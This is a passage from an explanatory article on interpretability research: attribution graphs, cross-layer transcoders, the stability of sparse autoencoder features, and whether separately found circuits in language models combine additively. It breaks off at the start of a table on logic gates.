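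The replacement model changes half of the answers, so it is a poor basis for explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the reconstruction errors back as constants and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. An attention pattern specifies how much each token draws on each earlier token, and a normalisation factor rescales a vector before a layer uses it. The local model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The adjustments guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

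### Building and scoring the graph

Once these quantities are frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, the total input it needs to become active. This allows an exact calculation of the direct influence of one feature on another. The attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features at each token, the reconstruction errors and the likely outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

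A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

w(s → t) = Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

where a_s is the activation of s, and d_{s,ℓ} is the vector it adds at layer ℓ. The sum runs over the layers from that of s to the last one before t. The matrix J_ℓ describes how a vector added at that layer and token reaches the position of t, either by staying in the residual stream or by passing through frozen attention heads. The total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges, h_t = Σ_s A(s → t).

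A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node sum to 1. If the matrix A now holds these rescaled weights, the influence over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Researchers prune an attribution graph by keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges. Two strong paths with opposite effects both count as important, even if they cancel each other out.

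Two scores measure how much of the computation the features capture. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back through features to the prompt's tokens rather than to reconstruction errors. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens, with more weight given to influential nodes. This score differs from circuit completeness, which researchers measure by ablating the circuit. On one example prompt, a graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders.

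Replacement and completeness scores rise as reconstruction improves. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They fixed the total number of active features but let training distribute them freely across the layers. Their version left 27.1% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained with 360 active features per token, while the standard method left 32.2% unexplained with 452. Its graphs also had higher replacement and completeness scores.

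Testing whether the original model uses the same mechanism requires interventions on that model, since neither score measures this. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded the effect on later features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72. In a broader test, they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Short links are therefore more trustworthy than the long chains that an explanation of a compound task would need.

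The frozen attention patterns are another limitation. When the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the name came from its earlier occurrence, but not why the model attended to that occurrence. The graph therefore misses the main part of any task that mostly involves choosing where to attend.

### From Dallas to Austin

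The best-known attribution graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by recalling a memorised association between the two cities, or by first working out that Dallas is in Texas.

The graph contains two routes from Dallas to Austin. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that promote "Austin". The second route, a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, operates alongside the first.

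Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the capital-naming features mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the capital-naming features and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

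They then built a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the California features in it. Suppressing Texas and activating California in the original prompt changed the answer to "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some required stronger activation.

These experiments are good evidence for an intermediate Texas step, but they are less precise than the graph. Researchers often have to push features to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero changes too little. Some agreement with the graph is also automatic, because suppressing a feature while the attention patterns are frozen must have the predicted direct effect on the next feature. Effects further along the chain are the real test. The changed answers are the strongest evidence because the procedure doesn't guarantee them.

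The California features came from another graph, but the rest of the mechanism for the Dallas prompt could use them. This suggests that the two graphs have a part that can be swapped between them. The whole model was still running, however, as in the experiment with China and Nigeria, so the swap does not test whether the two graphs can be joined.

### Arithmetic features in other contexts

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92. In another, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. Together, the routes give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. But when they suppressed the feature for the final 9, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given 92.

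Lindsey and colleagues found the same 6-plus-9 feature active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. The citation's graph contained five features recognisable from the simple arithmetic graphs, along with features for when the journal was founded. Replacing the 6-plus-9 feature with one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

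This is a better example of reuse than overlap between two similar grammar tasks, because the texts have little in common except the sum. The intervention also shows that the feature matters in the new context. However, the arithmetic graph does not contain the earlier steps in which the model detects that a citation requires addition and finds the right numbers.

Reuse is also more complicated when the sum is only an intermediate step. On "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but they also contribute to the steps leading to 27. Other features detect the type of expression and favour the second use. A graph for 4 + 5 alone would include the push towards 9 but would not need to include the features that override it. These features resemble the bridge nodes that Sheng and Fu found in compound proofs.

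Pruning can hide features that prompts share. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The groups could still be exchanged between prompts. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt produced a suitable synonym in each language, although the synonym features needed about four times their normal activation.

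### What joining graphs requires

Attribution graphs from two prompts cannot simply be merged, because their edge weights depend on the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature on one token would add 2 to a feature on a later token if the attention weight between the tokens were 1. If the attention weight is 0.9 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, the edge between the features has a weight of 1.8 in the first graph and 0.2 in the second. Neither value, nor their average, predicts the edge's weight on a new prompt.

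A joined graph can also lack nodes that the compound task needs. Suppose a feature activates when its input exceeds 1. It receives 0.7 on one prompt and 0.6 on another, so it is inactive on both and appears in neither graph. A prompt that supplies both inputs gives it 1.3 and activates it. Graphs can also miss features that other features keep inactive. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are inactive when the model recognises the subject of a question. A graph of a correct answer omits them by default, although their inactivity helps explain the answer.

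Two graphs may represent the same step with different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. Features also tended to be narrower in larger dictionaries. Counting shared features would therefore underestimate how much these twelve graphs have in common.

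Researchers usually group features with similar roles into a supernode. For example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts and spellings, but on this prompt they all supply the letter D, so researchers can treat them as one node. A prompt about digital cameras might need a different grouping, since the first letter would not matter. Supernodes with the same label in separate graphs may therefore have different functions.

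Ameisen and colleagues tried to form supernodes automatically by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Automation is easier when researchers know what they are looking for. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, searched for features that represent a word the model is about to use. A feature qualified if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either promoted the word directly or had the word in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly. The resulting groups were similar to those found by manual search. Deng and colleagues instead grouped features that were active together, which does not require a target word.

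### Weights that hold on every prompt

The fixed part of the link between two transcoder features offers another way to join graphs. For a cross-layer transcoder, it is

V(s → t) = (Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}) · e_t

where the sum again covers the layers between the two features. A map of these weights would need no prompt, but many of them are misleading. With millions of features sharing one residual stream, some decoder and encoder vectors overlap by accident. Two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the most extreme positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active on the same token. Some of these links may be used on text outside the sample, but the result suggests a great deal of interference.

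One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often the features are active together:

V′(s → t) = V(s → t) × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is an average over many tokens. A weight of 5 becomes 0 if the two features never occur together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this removed many unrelated connections from the top of the list. But it also gave high scores to some links with tiny original weights, so it does more than remove interference.

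The correction has two drawbacks for combining circuits. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the correction removes the real link between them. A link that matters only when two tasks are combined will also score low if such combinations are rare in the data, so it might be mistaken for interference even though the compound task needs it.

Restricting the map to one kind of task worked better. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining links made sense. Features for the individual numbers fed features for pairs of digits, which fed features for the sum. The map extends the graph for 36 + 59 to other addition problems, but it still covers only links within one token's residual stream, not those that pass through attention heads.

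Researchers could also train features to have fewer connections from the start. *Sparsely-connected cross-layer transcoders* describes an early attempt in which each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Many of the features and connections were interpretable, but limiting the connections increased reconstruction error.

### Studies of many graphs

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, replicated and extended Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. Two studies from 2026 show how far researchers can generalise from one graph to others.

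Hanna and Ameisen studied planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model must anticipate the word "accountant". They computed a separate graph for each example and found the planning features in it. They measured what share of the influence between the input and the output passed through those features, and averaged this share over the dataset without joining the graphs.

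Only the largest of the five models chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. When models chose it correctly, more influence passed through the planning features than when they failed. Even then, these features carried only a small share of the influence, probably because much of it came from features that promote both articles. Ablating the planning features made models less likely to choose "an". Multiplying the features' activation by five made models much more likely to choose "an" where they had failed to. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models tend to choose anyway.

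The features for "accountant" and for another profession can be entirely different but have the same role in their graphs. Averaging over roles can therefore reveal a pattern that counting shared features would miss, but it does not test whether one joined graph could handle all the examples. The pattern is also limited, since the Qwen-3 models showed little of the long-range planning that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which often selected a rhyming word before beginning the line.

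Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended attribution graphs to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that accepts images as well as text. They trained a transcoder for each of its 34 layers and had people group the features into circuits. They also tried "circuit patching", which transplants part of one circuit into another with a similar structure and checks whether it has the same effect there. This is close to a direct test of whether parts are interchangeable. However, they judged the results by inspecting the model's predictions. They also ran the experiments with transcoders in place of the original MLP blocks, so a successful transplant is evidence about the original model only to the extent that the transcoders work in the same way as those blocks.

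### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that training can lead a cross-layer transcoder to represent a chain of steps as several direct effects. If the model computes B from A and then C from B, the graph may show A directly causing both B and C. This would make a containment test unreliable, because the circuit for the compound task would seem to lack the step from B to C even though the model uses it.

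The article demonstrates this in a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

For example, if a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. The second layer uses the first layer's results to compute ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

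A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table, in which four first-layer features each responded to one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and produced the second layer's output directly. Cutting the connection between the layers of the real network destroys the answer, but the transcoder's circuit implies that the answer does not depend on this connection.

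The training objective encourages such shortcuts because giving an active feature another output increases the penalty less than activating a second feature does. The penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature with an activation of 1 contributes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the joined vector has length √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features would have a total length of 2. The penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues also levels off for large values, so the extra output adds even less to it.

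The evidence from language models is less direct because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the measured contribution to the output came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but was spread evenly across layers with per-layer transcoders. This early concentration could partly reflect the legitimate merging of repeated features. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged that cross-layer graphs can hide steps in a model's computation. In their Copenhagen example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph didn't show this.

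One reader of the article argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the small network on values other than +1 and −1. The reply was that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still take different steps. The reader's standard may be enough for someone who only wants to predict answers, but anyone who wants to edit an intermediate step or reuse it in another circuit has to know that the step exists.

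Zhuo and colleagues' results suggest that the shift towards early layers is only partial in larger models. In Qwen3-8B, the early layers received more active features than their reconstruction difficulty would suggest, and the last layer had fewer than one per token. But active features peaked at about 14 per token in layer 16 of 36, so the middle layers kept a substantial role. These counts do not establish that the middle-layer features represent the right steps.

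Using a separate transcoder for each layer removes the incentive to skip layers, but it makes paths longer and lowers replacement scores. The resulting circuit may still be unfaithful, because a transcoder can match a layer's output while using a different mechanism. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, demonstrates this with a simple network that computes absolute values.

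## Are sparse features stable enough to build with?

A saved feature circuit is a list of entries in one dictionary. If another team trains a dictionary for the same layer, or the same team trains a larger one, some of those entries may have no counterpart and others may respond to different words. Researchers can compare and combine circuits from separate studies only if such mismatches are rare. Even within a single dictionary, a feature has to be active wherever its label applies.

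### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often divide a broad feature into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". This split is fairly harmless, since a researcher who finds both features can include both in the circuit.

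Absorption is harder to notice. The same study found a feature that seemed to detect tokens starting with S but was inactive on "short", even though the model can name the word's first letter. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" feature's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the general feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating the "short" feature hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

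The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the activation at "short" is s + w, where s and w are orthogonal unit vectors, s for "starts with S" and w for everything else about the word. If the SAE has a separate feature for each, both have an activation of 1 and the total is 2. But the SAE can also learn the combined direction (s + w)/√2, which reconstructs the same vector with a single activation of √2, about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. The general "starts with S" feature must then be inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would contain s twice.

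Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data built from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE merged the pair in this way and still recovered the other two.

Absorption can spoil a saved feature set in several ways. Ablating the general feature to remove first-letter information leaves that information intact for "short". Ablating the "short" feature as well fixes this but also deletes the rest of the word's meaning. If the examples used in the search did not include "short", the circuit will probably lack that feature. A containment test can also fail, because a compound task that needs the first letter of "short" will use the "short" feature, while the circuit for the simple task contains the general one.

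Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more often in wider and sparser dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report the same trend from a benchmark of over 200 dictionaries. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 features made absorption worse for every design except Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that the first features must rebuild the activation without the later ones. But Matryoshka SAEs may be less consistent. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), they scored 0.47 on one measure of consistency, compared with 0.77 for the simpler TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features.

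### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would settle on the model's real features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken down further).

One test of completeness is to move features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and check whether the reconstruction improves. An improvement means the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, while a worse reconstruction means it mostly duplicated what was already there. Features whose cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE for GPT-2 small, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 features, including one that responded to the phrase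 "make sure".

Researchers tested whether features can be broken into simpler ones by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a first. The second SAE expressed each of 49,152 features as a combination of about four out of 2,304 simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into several features, including ones for science, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the breakdown is far from exact.

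Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. If there are three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because each object then activates only one feature instead of two.

Dictionary size can change the measured overlap between two circuits even when the model stays the same. Suppose one task is to name the colour and another is to name the shape. With the small dictionary, the first circuit contains the three colour features and the second contains the three shape features, so they share nothing. With the large dictionary, both circuits contain the same nine features, so they overlap completely.

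Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task. That is sensible for studying one behaviour, but two circuits found with different dictionaries share no nodes at which they could be merged. The study covered only two language models and no very large SAEs, but its results give little reason to expect that more features would solve the problem.

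### The same dictionary trained twice

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of a single feature in the other SAE. The SAEs shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features.

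More training raised the overlap and larger dictionaries lowered it. An older SAE design, which penalises total activity, gave more stable features than TopK. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had good descriptions, so a good description does not guarantee that a feature will reappear in another SAE. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google had used the same starting seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection. Agreement among those SAEs may therefore overstate how reproducible their features are.

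Circuit searches select features with large effects, and these seem to be more stable than most. In a random sample of 100 features from the Llama dictionary, 70 would have no counterpart after retraining. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. This is much higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder vectors had to match.

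Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. To compare these stable and unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of each from the reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. They removed four times as many unstable features, because those are active less often, but removing the stable ones still worsened predictions far more. The unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings. A circuit for subject-verb agreement may therefore reappear more reliably after retraining than one for spelling.

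The unstable features differed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time, so they are not simply noise. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same map with different pairs of axes, one using north and east and the other northeast and northwest. This suggests researchers should save the region a group of features covers instead of the separate features. However, the region had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable features, so finding the same region again is much weaker evidence than finding the same feature.

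Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several SAEs and built a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as a normal SAE. This is a practical way to get more durable features, though it requires training several dictionaries first.

### Small circuits of ordinary neurons

Neurons avoid the retraining problem because they are part of the model. The main objection to using them was that their circuits were too large, until Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits. Two changes explain why their result differs from the 2024 comparison on Pythia-70M.

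The first change was to measure neurons inside the MLP block instead of coordinates of the block's output. Each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, which makes separate neurons more likely to learn separate roles. A single active neuron changes nearly every coordinate of the output, so a circuit made of those coordinates may need hundreds of nodes to describe what one neuron did. Measuring inside the block closed much of the gap, but neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits when the scores were computed with integrated gradients.

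The second change was relevance patching. In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron's activation is the product of two quantities. If these are 3 and 4, the activation is 12. Multiplying each quantity by its slope gives 3 × 4 and 4 × 3, which add up to 24, twice the activation. Relevance patching halves the slopes, so each quantity gets a score of 6 and the total is 12. These scores closed the rest of the gap. The same method improved circuits from MLP-output SAEs only slightly and did not improve those from residual-stream SAEs. Neurons also did well when the search used single sentences instead of matched pairs.

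Arora and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the capital of the state containing Dallas, this time with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's activity changed the model's top answer. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

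This is strong evidence that some useful steps correspond to a few neurons. But the 23 neurons were a hand-picked part of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. Although the set of neurons is fixed, the model may also use different ones on different examples of a task.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

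Transcoders may be relearning many of the MLP's neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these "neuron features" made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on model size, but 58% to 83% of feature activations. For all but one of the 13 transcoders, they also made up at least 40% of the late-layer nodes in attribution graphs. They were much rarer in early layers.

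Neuron features were also the most likely to reappear after retraining. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting weights. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, 9,800 reappeared in the second transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. When each had a million, only about 22,000 reappeared, and roughly half of those were neuron features. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of stable features.

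Another test compared the transcoder's Jacobian with that of the original MLP block. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly a small change in each input affects each output. The cosine similarity between the two tables was about 0.3. Neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05. The full transcoder therefore matched the block's response to small changes rather poorly, and nearly all of the match came from neurons it had copied.

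The comparison with a sparsified MLP suggests the same thing. The researchers kept only the few dozen most active neurons at each token, counting positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate units. This alone changed the model's predictions a lot. After they trained a small linear correction, the predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder, even though the sparsified MLP reconstructed the block's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to matter little to the model's behaviour.

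These results cast doubt on the remaining features as building blocks but do not show that they are useless. The Jacobian describes only small changes, but circuit experiments often make large ones. The main experiments also used transcoders with one dictionary per layer, on models in which every neuron is available for every token, whereas many current models send each token to a few specialised MLP blocks.

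### A model with known features

Researchers usually cannot check a dictionary against the model's true features because nobody knows what those are. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model for which the answer is known. It has five layers and learned from simple children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active ones may contribute at each token:

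MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Here each row of V_in determines what activates a neuron, each column of V_out is the vector that the neuron adds to the output, and TopK sets all but the eight largest activations to zero, so the output is always a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Descriptions of them predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

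Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. They matched each true output vector to the most similar feature direction, and the average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter of the SAE's. The transcoder also did better with other sparsity levels and training designs, so its advantage does not depend on having exactly the same form as the MLP block.

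The SAE's failure is more striking than the transcoder's success, because the output was a sparse sum from a dictionary of the right size and training still did not find the correct answer. A method that fails under ideal conditions deserves less trust elsewhere. The transcoder's success is harder to generalise. Ordinary models have no rule that only eight neurons may contribute, nobody knows how many features a dictionary for them should have, and they may not have one correct set of features. An average similarity of 0.71 also leaves plenty of room for error in a long circuit.

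Results can vary widely between tests of this kind. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Two common SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. A third design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found the underlying directions, but neither percentage can be used as an estimate for a real language model.

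Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP block with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse model's MLP block. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each ordinary neuron's activity. One ordinary neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. If real models compress features in a similar way, a circuit with few neurons may still be hard to interpret.

### What learned dictionaries still offer

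Dictionaries can separate such mixtures. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that combined a few neurons and responded only to "red". They also tested 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself for 76% of them, while single neurons almost never were. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but harder to interpret when the test included weaker activations. It is still uncertain whether the model uses all these finer features.

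There is also evidence that dictionaries capture something the model has learned. Shi and colleagues discuss tests of SAEs whose feature directions stayed random while the rest of the SAE was trained. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, so readable descriptions alone are weak evidence that a dictionary reflects what the model learned. But in a test closer to what circuit research requires, researchers could change only a few features to control the model's answer on the task with Mary and John, and they controlled it much better with a trained dictionary than with random directions.

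For many purposes, one fixed dictionary is enough. Two circuits from the same SAE can be merged even if a second SAE would have divided the activations differently. An edit such as SHIFT is useful if it improves the classifier. Absorption can still cause gaps, but researchers can look for them by testing the saved features on new words. Showing that two tasks share parts of the model needs more than one dictionary, because the overlap between the colour and shape circuits went from none to complete when only the dictionary changed. Repeating the comparison with another seed and another dictionary size would show whether the overlap depends on the dictionary.

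## What must hold for separately found circuits to add up?

Two circuits that each work alone can fail together, even if they come from the same dictionary and researchers have labelled every feature correctly. Predicting their combined behaviour from separate tests requires four assumptions. Features must add linearly, so that the activation with both circuits running is the sum of the vectors each contributes. The two circuits' feature directions must overlap little, or later layers will respond to one circuit's activity as if it were the other's. The circuits' effects on the output must be close to additive. Everything outside each circuit must also behave as it did when researchers found that circuit.

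Features that add linearly in the residual stream can still have non-additive effects on the output. For example, if a later feature promotes "Austin" only when the "Texas" and "say a capital" features are both present, removing either one removes the answer, and removing the other as well has no further effect.

### When separate effects add up

Let x be the feature activations in one layer and m(x) the metric. Ablating the features in circuit A changes the activations by δ_A, and ablating those in circuit B changes them by δ_B. If the changes are not too large, a second-order expansion gives

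m(x + δ) − m(x) ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g holds the slope of the metric with respect to each feature. H holds the second derivatives, so its entry Hᵢⱼ is the amount by which the slope for feature i changes when feature j rises by one unit. The separate effects are

E(A) ≈ g·δ_A + ½ δ_AᵀHδ_A

E(B) ≈ g·δ_B + ½ δ_BᵀHδ_B

Putting δ_A + δ_B into the same expansion gives all of these terms and one more:

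E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B) ≈ δ_AᵀHδ_B = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ

where i runs over the features in A and j over those in B. The effects add up if this cross term is small. Each circuit's own curvature cancels out, so the model can respond to either circuit in a highly nonlinear way, as long as changing one does not alter its sensitivity to the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the metric is m = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2ab, with features a = 2 and b = 3, so m = 3.1. Ablating a lowers the metric by 2.2 and ablating b lowers it by 2.1, which add up to 4.3, but ablating both lowers it by only 3.1. The gap of 1.2 is the cross term, 0.2 × 2 × 3. Attribution patching would compute both separate effects exactly, because the metric is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, but their sum would still overstate the effect of ablating both.

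Attribution scores contain only the first-order part, gᵢδᵢ. Adding up the scores of several features therefore assumes that the cross terms are small, even within a single circuit. The integrated gradients that Marks and colleagues use correct for each feature's own curvature, but they vary one feature at a time, so they also omit the cross terms.

Small interactions between features can accumulate, because 20 features form 190 pairs. If each feature alone lowers the metric by 0.1, the separate effects add up to 2.0. An interaction of 0.01 per pair could shift the joint effect by 1.9 if all the interactions have the same sign. If the signs are random, the interactions mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.14.

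Ablations are often too large for an expansion to be accurate. A ReLU, for example, has no curvature anywhere except at its threshold, but an ablation can push it across. Four runs of the model give the exact interaction:

I = m(intact) − m(A ablated) − m(B ablated) + m(both ablated)

This number also equals the difference between A's effect in the intact model and A's effect once B is removed. The effects of A and B therefore add up if and only if A has the same effect with and without B. But a merge test removes far more than B, so effects that add up in the full model may not add up in the union of two circuits.

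Normalisation alone can change how much a circuit matters, because it rescales every vector to a standard length. If circuit A contributes a component of 3 to a vector of length 10, its share is 0.3. If circuit B then adds a component of length 10 at right angles to that vector, the length rises to 14.1 and A's share falls to 0.21, even though no feature in A has changed.

The derivation covers a single layer, so circuits that feed one another need separate treatment. Suppose circuit A affects the output only through circuit B, and ablating either one lowers the metric by 2.0. Ablating both also lowers it by 2.0, even if every step is linear. Adding the separate effects gives 4.0 because it counts the same path twice.

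Whether effects add up also depends on the metric. If the right verb leads the wrong one by 4 logits, two changes that each lower the lead by 3 may together lower it by exactly 6. But if these are the only two options, the probability of the right verb falls from 98% to 73% after either change alone and to 12% after both, so the joint loss is 86 percentage points, while the separate losses sum to only 50.

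### What logic gates do to separate effects

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses a tiny transformer to show that measuring each component's effect separately can mislead. Two attention heads feed one node. Each head outputs 1, or 0 when ablated, and x is the sum of their outputs. The node computes AND as ReLU(x − 1) and OR as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). For an "ADDER" gate, the node outputs x itself, and the second head outputs 1.5 instead of 1.

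| Gate | Effect of ablating head 1 | Effect of ablating head 2 | Sum | Effect of ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
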